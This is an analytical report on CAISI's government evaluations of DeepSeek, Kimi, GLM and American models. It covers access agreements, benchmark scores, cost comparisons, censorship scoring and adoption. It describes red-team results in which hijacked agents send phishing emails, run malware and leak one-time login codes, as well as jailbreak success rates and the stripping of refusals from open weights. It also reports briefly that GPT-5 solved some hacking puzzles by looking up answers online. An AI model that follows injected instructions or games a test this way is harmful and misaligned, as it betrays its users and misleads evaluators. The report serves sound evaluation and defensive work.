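CAISI switched off only the filters and left in place the refusals that developers had trained into each model, American or Chinese, so a model that refused part of a task could still score below its real ability. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights and could have removed its refusals without asking anyone, but it would have needed special versions of the American models from their developers.

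When CAISI moved from testing capabilities to testing safeguards, it turned the American models' filters back on, because it now wanted to find out what a member of the public could get the models to do. The right setting depends on the purpose of the test, and a tester can choose it only with the developer's help.

### Arguments about voluntary access

The agreements' main weakness is that developers can decline them, as Meta did for at least part of 2026. CAISI had tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, but that model was open-weight. If a company keeps its weights private and signs no agreement, CAISI can test only the product available to any customer.

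In practice, the government can make it uncomfortable for developers to refuse. Axios noted that the May agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering clearance of new models before release. Companies that expect compulsory rules have a good reason to cooperate beforehand, though the timing alone doesn't show that this was why the three signed. If developers are cooperating because they fear regulation, they might cooperate less once it seems less likely.

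A developer that signs an agreement can negotiate its terms, such as which model versions CAISI sees and how long it has to test them. CAISI needs the same few companies to give it access to their next models, so its staff have a reason to avoid disputes over the current ones. There is no public evidence that this has softened a finding, but NIST has described the terms only in outline, and outsiders would have trouble noticing if that had happened.

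Developers may also see the results first, as Anthropic did in 2024. This is plainly right for a security flaw, since publishing it before the company has fixed it would help attackers. The case for keeping a general score private is much weaker, because reporting that a model solves 40% of a set of hacking puzzles would barely help attackers and would help the public judge the company's own claims.

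The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI "rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". "Entirely" is too strong, because no developer hires CAISI or pays its staff. But CAISI has published so few of its results on American models that the public has little besides those company-controlled evaluations to rely on. The federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and decide which auditor examines which developer. Companies that opt in would fund it through fees, so it too would depend partly on their willingness to take part.

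The White House has instead left the choice of auditors to the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on independent audits and internal controls, which keeps the United States on a self-regulatory path, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* reports that the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. These auditors will have the conflict of interest that worries the federation. CAISI has an advantage over them because it depends on developers for access but not for money.

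The best reply to all these objections is that cooperation has given CAISI access that no current federal law guarantees. Even Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 only invites developers to lend the government their most capable models, for up to 30 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Nobody can buy a copy of GPT-5.5 without its filters, so CAISI depends on the developer to provide one. If CAISI gave up its agreements in protest at their limits, it would know less about American models and gain no new powers.

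Some of what the companies provide would also be hard to compel. During critical periods, Anthropic kept daily contact with the testers and held frequent technical discussions. A law could require a company to hand over a model and its documents, but making engineers show testers the weak spots would be much harder. This strongly supports keeping voluntary cooperation, but it is a weak argument against adding a legal minimum, because companies could still choose to give more than the law required.

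### Testing Chinese models without an agreement

No PRC developer has an agreement with CAISI, so CAISI tests the models it can download. For Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. In some ways this is better than its access to American models, because Z.ai could not set terms, watch the tests or withdraw the model, and CAISI didn't need Z.ai's goodwill to publish the results.

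The arrangement works less well before the weights are published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI and the British institute published their assessment on July 23. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of what they called "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. This made the estimate less certain than those for the other models. CAISI could have asked an American partner for a suitable version before the launch.

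Evaluators also cannot assess the filters on a Chinese company's own service by testing downloaded weights. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service and warned that results there might differ, especially for security and safeguards. Its findings on safeguards apply to people who run the model themselves, and the protections on Z.ai's service could be stronger or weaker.

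## September 2025: DeepSeek's capability and cost

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on September 30, 2025, ten weeks after the Action Plan. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The report ran to 69 pages, according to Mireles's *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek* (2025). It was the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models published by a government agency, according to Axios's *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

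### The models and the tests

The DeepSeek models were R1, the reasoning model from January; R1-0528, an update to R1; and V3.1, the newest. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August, two weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5, and priced it to undercut OpenAI, as Goldman (2025) reported in *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller, cheaper GPT-5-mini, and the open-weight gpt-oss, along with Anthropic's Opus 4.

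CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The rest presumably covered security and censorship. According to NIST, some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, wrote that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the developers' services. CAISI could have done this with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but not with GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are private.

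The table shows the percentage of tasks that six of the models solved on eight of the performance benchmarks. CAISI listed these scores in December 2025, next to its results for another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known flaws in web applications | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
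| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU | Similar questions in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
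| SMT 2025 | High-school competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | High-school competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

The Cybench scores are not comparable with those from the 2024 tests, which counted a puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. This time CAISI seems to have averaged over repeated attempts, because 73.5% of 40 puzzles is not a whole number.

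### Where DeepSeek trailed

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, but the US models' lead varied widely from test to test. Opus 4 scored 66.7% on CVE-Bench while V3.1 scored 36.7%, a gap of 30 percentage points, but the two were only 1.2 points apart on MMLU-Pro.

In its summary of the report, NIST wrote that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and hacking. The percentage is relative to the number of tasks DeepSeek's model solved. GPT-5 solved 84% more Cybench tasks than V3.1, while Opus 4 solved 22% more SWE-Bench Verified tasks, a lead of 12 percentage points. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* accordingly gives a range of 20% to 80%. The lower end depends on picking the best American model separately for each benchmark, because GPT-5 solved only 15% more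 SWE-Bench Verified tasks than V3.1.

Much of the pattern probably comes from the length of the tasks. An MMLU-Pro question requires one correct choice. To break into a web application, an agent has to find the flaw, write an attack, run it, read the error message and try again, and a single bad mistake can ruin the attempt. If a task has 20 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 67% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36% of the time, so a 3-point gap per step becomes a 31-point gap per task. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker.

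The knowledge tests also had little room left to show differences between models. Every model in the table scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek's January model, R1, and its August model, V3.1, were only 1.5 points apart on it, although V3.1 solved more than twice as much of Cybench. MMLU-Pro is therefore a poor measure of the gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI.

Training probably mattered too, because the mathematics and programming problems that DeepSeek used to train R1 gave it little practice at operating a computer over many steps. R1 solved 25.4% of SWE-Bench Verified, R1-0528 44.6% and V3.1 54.8%. DeepSeek more than doubled its score in seven months, so its early weakness in this kind of work did not last.

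The mathematics results were mixed. V3.1 trailed GPT-5 by 14 points on OTIS-AIME, more than it trailed Opus 4 on SWE-Bench Verified. But OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap amounts to about four problems. On SMT 2025, which has 58 problems, the gap was under six points.

### How far the scores depend on the setup

According to NIST, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench hacking puzzle by looking up the answer online, and no such cases for R1 or R1-0528. This flaw favored GPT-5, but even if each case accounted for one whole puzzle out of 40, removing them would lower its score by 7.5 points and leave it far ahead of V3.1.

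Developers' own scores on the software benchmark tended to be higher than CAISI's. Daily Security Review reports that CAISI's researchers attributed this to differences in agent software, token budgets, available tools and benchmark versions, and to chance. A common setup does not distort a comparison if it lowers every score by a similar amount, but it does if it suits one model better than another. In 2026 CAISI saw such an effect with GLM-5.2, whose mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt that Z.ai had supplied. An effect that large could explain V3.1's deficit on SMT 2025 but could hardly explain a 30-point gap on CVE-Bench.

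### Weighted tokens

An agent's score also depends on how long it is allowed to keep trying. One model may do in a single step what another does in five, so limiting the number of steps would be crude. CAISI therefore developed a budget in weighted tokens, which counts the text a model writes at a higher rate than the text it reads.

Reading needs special treatment because an agent rereads its whole record at every step, so it may read the first instructions hundreds of times in a long task. *How Do Coding Agents Spend Your Money?*, a study of agents that write software, found that repeated text made up most of the tokens and most of the cost in all five phases of the work. Developers charge much less for repeated text than for new text because their servers can store, or cache, the results of processing it the first time.

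CAISI's formula, which it restated in its report on GLM-5.2, adds up:

- output tokens, which the model writes, at 100%;
- unique input tokens, which count each piece of text once, at 23%;
- total input tokens, which count every reading, at 2%.

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 500,000 different tokens, but rereads them so often that it reads 10 million in total. Its weighted total is 100,000 + (0.23 × 500,000) + (0.02 × 10,000,000) = 100,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 415,000. An unweighted count would be 10.1 million, 94% of it from rereading. In 2026 CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified, so this agent would have 85,000 left.

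Unique text counts in both input terms, so the first reading of a token costs 25% as much as writing one, and each later reading costs 2%. These ratios are fairly close to those in American developers' pricing. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) listed OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.4 mini, where new input costs 17% as much as output and cached input just under 2%. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro are 50% and 0.4%.

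CAISI's budgets were equal in weighted tokens, not in money. A customer with $10 to spend could let a cheap model work for longer than an expensive one, and the cheap model might then solve more tasks. Leaving out this advantage is reasonable in a test of what models can do with the same amount of work, but it means the capability scores don't show which model is the best value.

### The 35% cost finding

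CAISI assessed cost separately. According to NIST, one American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to perform at a similar level across the 13 performance benchmarks.

According to Daily Security Review, CAISI chose a smaller model so that it could compare two models of about the same ability, though it acknowledged in its report that the match was imperfect. CAISI described its selection method in more detail in 2026, when it chose a model to compare with V4 Pro. It ruled out American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. It then calculated the cost of running each model at its developer's listed prices, counting only the tasks that both had solved.

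DeepSeek V3.1 cost more than twice as much as GPT-5-mini for input tokens but less for output tokens. V3.1 cost $0.60 per million input tokens and $1.70 per million output tokens, according to Princeton University's page *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)*. GPT-5-mini cost $0.25 and $2.00, according to LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-R1 vs GPT-5 mini*. These prices alone don't determine how much it costs to solve a task with either model.

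If both models read a 1,000-token question and write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, V3.1 costs 1.8 cents and GPT-5-mini costs 2.0 cents. If they work as agents, reading 500,000 tokens and writing 20,000, V3.1 costs 33 cents and GPT-5-mini costs 17 cents, without discounts for cached text. When both models use the same number of tokens, V3.1 is cheaper only if it writes at least a sixth more tokens than it reads, which agents rarely do.

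Models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. *How Do Coding Agents Spend Your Money?* ranked models by token use, and the ranking was consistent across 230 tasks that every model solved and 100 that every model failed. Wordiness therefore seems to be a trait of the model, and a wordy model can be expensive to use even if its price per token is low. The research firm SemiAnalysis also argues that cost per task is the figure that matters.

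Comparing costs only on tasks that both models solved leaves out the money spent on failures. Suppose model A spends $1.00 on each of 100 tasks and solves 80, while model B spends $0.70 on each and solves 50. On the tasks that both solved, B looks 30% cheaper. But counting all spending, A costs $1.25 per solved task and B costs $1.40. The method therefore favors whichever model fails more often. Ticong reports that GPT-5-mini matched or beat V3.1 on performance, so if CAISI used this method in 2025, it probably made DeepSeek's relative cost look slightly better than it was.

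The result is good evidence that V3.1's prices did not make it the cheapest option for every buyer. It is weaker evidence for NIST's heading that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", because CAISI compared only one DeepSeek model with one American model, and an average over 13 benchmarks can hide large differences between them. The finding also did not hold in 2026, when CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

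### Lutnick's account of the results

In NIST's announcement, Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This is roughly right about GPT-5 and hacking, but wrong about MMLU-Pro, where all the models scored close together, and about American models in general. V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks in the table and higher than gpt-oss on six. Compared with gpt-oss, which also has open weights, V3.1 was better at science, mathematics and fixing software but worse at hacking.

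Lutnick also said, more carefully, that DeepSeek lagged "especially in cyber and software engineering" (quoted by Muchai in *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk*). This claim matches the measurements much better.

He also said that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The capability scores don't support this. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws in web applications is less useful to an attacker, so V3.1 was the less dangerous model on this measure. Only the report's other findings, on hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship, could support the claim of danger.

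CAISI was more cautious than Lutnick. It called the results preliminary and said that including a model in the report did not amount to recommending it, according to MeriTalk. The political reaction was closer to Lutnick's view. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios that he hoped the report would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

### Criticisms and replies

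The fullest published attack came from Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models, whose *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford wrote that DeepSeek's models did "slightly worse on certain benchmarks". That understates the gap on CVE-Bench as much as Lutnick's "far behind" overstates the gap on MMLU-Pro. Some of Hartford's other objections are better.

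Hartford complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama or the French company Mistral's models. CAISI had included gpt-oss, and the comparison with it was among the most favorable to DeepSeek in the report. But one model is a small sample of American open-weight AI, and the official summary of the performance results mentioned only the best American model. CAISI also tested models from only one Chinese developer, so its report could not show where Chinese AI as a whole stood. Still, DeepSeek was a sensible place to start, since NIST described it as a leading developer that had contributed to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

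Hartford also objected to the private benchmarks because outsiders can't reproduce them. The argument for keeping benchmarks private is that developers may train on public ones, deliberately or not. The objection hardly affects the main result, because the widest gaps in the table are on public benchmarks that anyone can run on DeepSeek's weights. The marketing firm Winsome Marketing argued more broadly on its blog that the choice of benchmarks and American models shaped the conclusions, though it gave CAISI credit for testing independently.

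Hartford argued that CAISI would not have written the report if DeepSeek did not threaten American companies' market share. That may well be true, and the Action Plan had openly called for studies of the competition. But a political motive for running the tests doesn't change a model's scores. The models' release dates matter more. Comparing R1 with GPT-5 would have given OpenAI the advantage of a model nearly seven months newer. CAISI based its main performance and cost findings on V3.1, which was slightly newer than GPT-5, so age does not explain the American lead.

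CAISI's claim was about the cost of completing tasks, so Hartford was mistaken in writing that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token." Hartford was also mistaken in writing that CAISI had provided no methodology, since Daily Security Review describes the report as explaining how CAISI had chosen the American model. A stronger objection is that CAISI used developers' listed prices even though anyone can download V3.1. Other companies can host the model and charge less, and a firm with spare hardware can run it without paying for tokens. The best reply is that listed prices are public and apply to every customer, whereas the cost of running a model privately depends on the hardware and how heavily it is used. CAISI's figure therefore applies to customers of DeepSeek's own service. Those who run the model themselves, often to keep their data away from China, would need a separate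 calculation.

### Later models

Newer models have since superseded all seven that CAISI tested. Replacements were already appearing in late 2025, when DeepSeek released V3.2 shortly after the releases of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, according to *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*. In April 2026, V4 Pro solved 74% of SWE-Bench Verified in CAISI's tests, more than either GPT-5 or Opus 4 had solved in September 2025. Prices have also changed. In 2026 the research firm Artificial Analysis found that DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost about three cents to run on its set of tests, against $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run*. Unlike CAISI, Artificial Analysis did not pair models of similar ability, so part of the difference is due to Sol being a stronger model.

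## September to December 2025: hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship and adoption

For the same report, CAISI tested how easily an attacker could turn DeepSeek's models against their users, how often the models helped with crime, and how closely they followed the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) line. It also tried to measure how widely the models had been adopted. Lutnick's claim that relying on foreign AI is dangerous depends on these findings.

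### Agent hijacking

CAISI ran its hijacking tests in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace it had used in January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. Agents built on R1-0528, the most resistant of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on GPT-5 and Opus 4, according to NIST. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files), ran malware and passed on users' login details.

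NIST gave only the ratio in its announcement, but accounts of the full report include some of the rates. R1 tried to pass on one-time login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, according to Ticong. V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none, according to Daily Security Review. V3.1, then DeepSeek's newest and most capable model, was easier to hijack than R1-0528, so DeepSeek's security had not improved along with its models' abilities.

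A ratio of 12 is less precise than it sounds. No rate can exceed 100%, so if 12 is the ratio of two average rates, the American average was at most about 8%. A small change in a rate that low changes the ratio a lot. For example, if 36% of attacks on DeepSeek worked, an American rate of 3% would make DeepSeek 12 times as easy to hijack, while a rate of 4% would make it nine times as easy.

The American rates are low but not reassuring, because an attacker can easily send more emails. If each email had an independent 4% chance of hijacking an agent, an attacker who sent 25 would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. At 37%, five emails would give a 90% chance. The attempts are not actually independent, since every attack fails on some tasks, but a company that gives an agent access to its email still needs protection outside the model, whichever model it picks.

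The results also depend on the choice of attacks. After its January experiments, NIST advised that "evaluations need to be adaptive", but when it announced the DeepSeek results, it did not say whether CAISI had tailored its attacks to each model. If CAISI used the same well-known attacks on all of them, the American models may have benefited from training against those attacks. If tailored attacks had worked on the American models 80% of the time in September, about as often as they had on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's models could have been hijacked at most 1.25 times as often, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

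CAISI also tested the open-weight gpt-oss and found it at least as robust as every DeepSeek model. That is a much weaker claim than "12 times", and gpt-oss may have been no harder to hijack than R1-0528. If so, the headline gap has more to do with two leading closed models than with the difference between American and Chinese models.

### Jailbreaks

In another test, CAISI used a well-known jailbreaking technique to send the models overtly malicious requests about harmful biology, hacking, cybercrime and other subjects. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them and the US reference models to 8%, according to NIST. This gap is much more robust than the hijacking ratio. Even if the US rate had been twice as high, the gap would still have been 78 percentage points.

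Researchers from the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had found much the same in January 2025. R1 blocked none of the 50 jailbreak prompts they tried, according to Fortune (2025). The sample was small, but if the researchers drew the prompts at random from a larger collection, they could be 95% confident that R1 would block at most about 6% of it. The prompts came from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and Cisco had run similar tests on American models, according to Gizmodo. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 failed 96% of the time and OpenAI's o1 about a quarter of the time.

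CAISI's headline figure measures how often a model responded, not how much the response would help a criminal, so confident but useless instructions can count. In its July 2026 tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI scored the amount of relevant detail separately and found that jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. DeepSeek's models were also worse at hacking than GPT-5, so although a jailbroken DeepSeek model would comply more often, it would give a hacker less capable help.

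People who have a model's weights can also remove its refusals, so in 2026 CAISI described its jailbreak results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse those models. The 94% figure is therefore most relevant to people who won't take the trouble to remove the refusals, and to businesses that offer a DeepSeek chatbot to the public, because strangers could use the chatbot to write scam emails.

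### Comparing open models with closed ones

NIST did not say in its announcement whether the developers' filters were on when CAISI attacked GPT-5 and Opus 4. In its July 2026 tests of safeguards and security, CAISI left the filters on for the closed American models and added none to the Chinese ones. If it did the same in 2025, the American models' 8% figure reflects the filters as well as the models' training.

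This arrangement is a fair test of what a buyer gets without extra work, but not of which developer trained its model better. A company that runs DeepSeek's weights can add its own filter. Hartford, a harsh critic of the report, recommends using a separate model, such as LlamaGuard or Qwen3Guard, to check requests and answers.

These effects are easier to separate in the open-weight models, which people can run without filters. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models assisted with most of the jailbroken requests and that the American models, including gpt-oss, did not.

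| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Tester | Harmful requests that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | China | Open | Cisco and University of Pennsylvania | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | United States | Open | Cisco | 96% |
| o1 | United States | Closed | Cisco | About 25% |
| R1-0528 | China | Open | CAISI | 94% |
| gpt-oss | United States | Open | CAISI | No more than half |
| US reference models | United States | Mostly closed | CAISI | 8% |

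Cisco and CAISI used different requests and jailbreaks, so their percentages can't be compared directly, but comparisons within each test are still useful. Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1, so American origin does not make a model hard to jailbreak. The gpt-oss model did much better than R1-0528, so publishing a model's weights does not by itself make it vulnerable to common jailbreaks.

The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek put less work into safety training. Hartford agrees, and calls the jailbreaking result "a resource issue". Two later Chinese models suggest that the weakness can be fixed. According to Ticong, Huawei says that DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version it produced with Zhejiang University, blocks nearly all common threats. In 2026 CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had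 tested. Chinese origin may still have an indirect effect if Chinese companies face less pressure than American ones to prevent this sort of misuse, but CAISI's tests can't show that.

Cisco's figure for Llama strengthens Hartford's complaint that CAISI left out Llama and Mistral. If CAISI had included Llama 3.1, an American model might well have scored about as badly as DeepSeek's. But Llama 3.1 was more than a year old by then, and gpt-oss was a fairer match for V3.1, which came out in the same month. Hartford's other claim, that the larger version of gpt-oss is "hilariously easy to jailbreak", doesn't necessarily contradict CAISI's results, because a model can resist one common jailbreaking technique and still be vulnerable to another.

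CAISI could measure the effect of the filters directly. It has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could ask to run the same attacks on their models with the filters on and off, and on DeepSeek's weights with and without a publicly available filter. Buyers could then tell from the four results how much of the American models' advantage they would get by adding a filter to DeepSeek.

### Scoring agreement with the party

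No standard test of CCP censorship existed, so CAISI made its own, according to Tom's Hardware. It asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, and checked the answers against CCP talking points. CAISI explained in December that a model's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of these points that it agrees with. For example, an answer that agreed with one of four talking points would score 25%.

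The people who chose the talking points strongly influenced the result, and NIST did not name them in either announcement. A statement that is part of the party's narrative can be true. For example, the party often says, correctly, that China has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. If CAISI published the questions and the talking points, outsiders could dispute individual entries and rerun the test on DeepSeek's weights.

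DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as the American models did, according to NIST. V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models, according to Ticong. On a set of 190 questions, those scores are equivalent to agreeing completely with the party on about 10 in English and 23 in Chinese, compared with about five for an American model. The fourfold figure fits the Chinese answers, but the ratio in English was about two.

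So V3.1 did not repeat most of the party's talking points, even in Chinese. But a model could repeat them every time someone asked about Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square massacre and still have a low average score if it answered everything else normally.

The score may also not capture refusals. A model that declines to discuss Tiananmen has not agreed with any talking points, so it would seem to score zero under CAISI's definition, even though the user has learned nothing. The security company Promptfoo measured refusals instead. In January 2025 it asked DeepSeek 1,156 questions and reported how many the model refused to answer, according to The Washington Times (2025).

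Chinese origin matters here, unlike in the jailbreak tests. In 2023 the Chinese government ordered companies to make their models follow "core socialist values". Promptfoo said the effect was visible "even in the open-source model", so downloading the weights doesn't avoid it. Just Security, arguing for restrictions on Chinese AI, likewise says that a company can run a model entirely on American hardware and still get answers that deny the Tiananmen massacre.

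Hartford isn't surprised that a model trained on Chinese data reflects Chinese perspectives, and says this is not a security vulnerability. Technically it isn't, since nobody has to break into anything, but Lutnick had asked CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence" as well as security flaws, so the test was within its mandate. Hartford also objects that CAISI did not test American models for American bias, which is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the results to call American models neutral. CAISI looked only for the talking points of one party, so its scores can't show which model is the least biased overall. A test that covered the favorite claims of several governments, including the American one, would be much better for that.

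### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI's next evaluation of a Chinese model was much shorter. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, on November 6, 2025, and CAISI published its results on December 12. CAISI judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, which was less than three months older.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking (% solved) | Compared with V3.1 (points) | Compared with GPT-5 (points) |
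|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 50.5 | +13.8 | −15.1 |
| Cybench | 40.0 | 0.0 | −33.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 56.2 | +1.4 | −6.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.3 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| MMMLU | 83.2 | +1.0 | −4.5 |
| GPQA | 83.8 | +4.5 | −3.1 |
| SMT 2025 | 93.1 | +6.9 | +1.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 84.3 | +6.7 | −7.6 |

"Modest" is fair overall, since the average gain over V3.1 was about four points, but it understates the result on CVE-Bench, where Kimi solved 38% more tasks than V3.1. Kimi did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, the other hacking benchmark, so either result alone would give a badly wrong idea of how fast Chinese models were improving at hacking. The seemingly large gains in mathematics amount to about four problems on SMT 2025 and two on OTIS-AIME. Kimi led GPT-5 on SMT 2025 by less than one problem.

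Kimi also beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks, and CAISI acknowledged that it had advanced the open-weight frontier. CAISI thought the release showed "growing depth" in Chinese AI because more companies were producing models at that level. The evaluation of Kimi partly addresses the complaint that CAISI's first report covered only one Chinese developer.

CAISI published no hijacking or jailbreak results for Kimi. Its December evaluation therefore can't show whether DeepSeek's weak security was typical of Chinese models in 2025 or specific to DeepSeek.

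### Why the language of a question matters

CAISI repeated the censorship test, this time in four languages. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the CCP talking points in Chinese, about the same as R1-0528, but with only 7% in English. Its agreement was minimal in Spanish and Arabic.

The difference has at least two possible explanations. Much of the Chinese text that a model learns from was written under censorship, so a model could learn the party's version of events without anyone intending it. Or Moonshot could have deliberately trained Kimi to give approved answers and concentrated on Chinese, the language that regulators and most domestic users would try. CAISI also ran GPT-5 in all four languages, which provides a limited comparison. In the DeepSeek report, the American models had scored no more than 3%, so exposure to Chinese text does not always produce a high score. But American developers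 may use less Chinese text or choose it differently, so their models' low scores are not strong evidence that Moonshot trained Kimi to censor its answers.

Whatever the cause, Kimi would seem nearly free of censorship to an evaluator who tested it only in English, and heavily censored to one who tested it only in Chinese. The English score is relevant to most American businesses, while the Chinese score matters more for Chinese speakers everywhere, including those who live outside China to escape censorship.

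CAISI warned against comparing scores across the two reports, because it had added questions and talking points in between. Kimi's 26% in Chinese and V3.1's 12% therefore don't show that Chinese models became twice as censored in three months. If a model scored 12% on the original 190 questions and 40% on another 190 about more sensitive subjects, its overall score would rise to 26% although the model had not changed. Kimi can be fairly compared with the models that CAISI ran on the new set, such as R1-0528.

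Just Security nevertheless says CAISI has found that this alignment deepens with every new Chinese model, in both English and Mandarin. CAISI's December results contradict this, since the most censored Chinese model it had tested was still R1-0528, from May 2025, which is older than both V3.1 and Kimi.

### What download counts show

The report's last measure was adoption. NIST said that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to about 11 times their earlier level. The growth started from a low base, because few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before it released R1. NIST also said that DeepSeek still lagged behind American models in adoption.

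Kimi was far less popular than R1 or gpt-oss. A month after its release, it had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same stage, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. So gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1, which had alarmed investors and Congress.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, handled 97.5 million requests for DeepSeek's V3.1 in the four weeks after its release. According to Ticong, this was about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison had received in its first month. If that model was gpt-oss, as seems likely, V3.1 received more requests even though gpt-oss had been downloaded more than R1.

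*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study of Chinese open-weight models, explains that adoption is hard to measure because anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model, so no single source of data covers all its users. A download may come from a student who tries a model once and deletes it, or from a hosting company that serves thousands of customers from that one copy. Kimi K2 models have a trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most of their users probably reach them through a host without downloading them. Kimi's low download count is therefore weaker evidence of low use than the same count would be for a small model.

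Download counts also exclude everyone who uses DeepSeek's app or website. These users have the clearest privacy problem, because their data goes to China.

CAISI also counted derivatives, which are altered versions of a model that other people make and upload. Since February 2025, more of the new derivatives on Hugging Face had come from Chinese models than from American ones, according to a page of the report that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce. Alibaba's models alone had more derivatives than those of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. Yet CAISI's first report tested none of Alibaba's models, and in December CAISI included one, Qwen3-Next-80B, only in the censorship comparison. Its findings on hijacking and jailbreaks therefore did not cover the Chinese models that developers were building on most.

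Derivatives may not keep the original model's faults either. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that researchers asked two models about detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. A DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence the camps existed. A second model, distilled from the first (trained on its outputs), answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Multiplying a censorship score by the number of downloads would therefore exaggerate how far the party's claims had spread.

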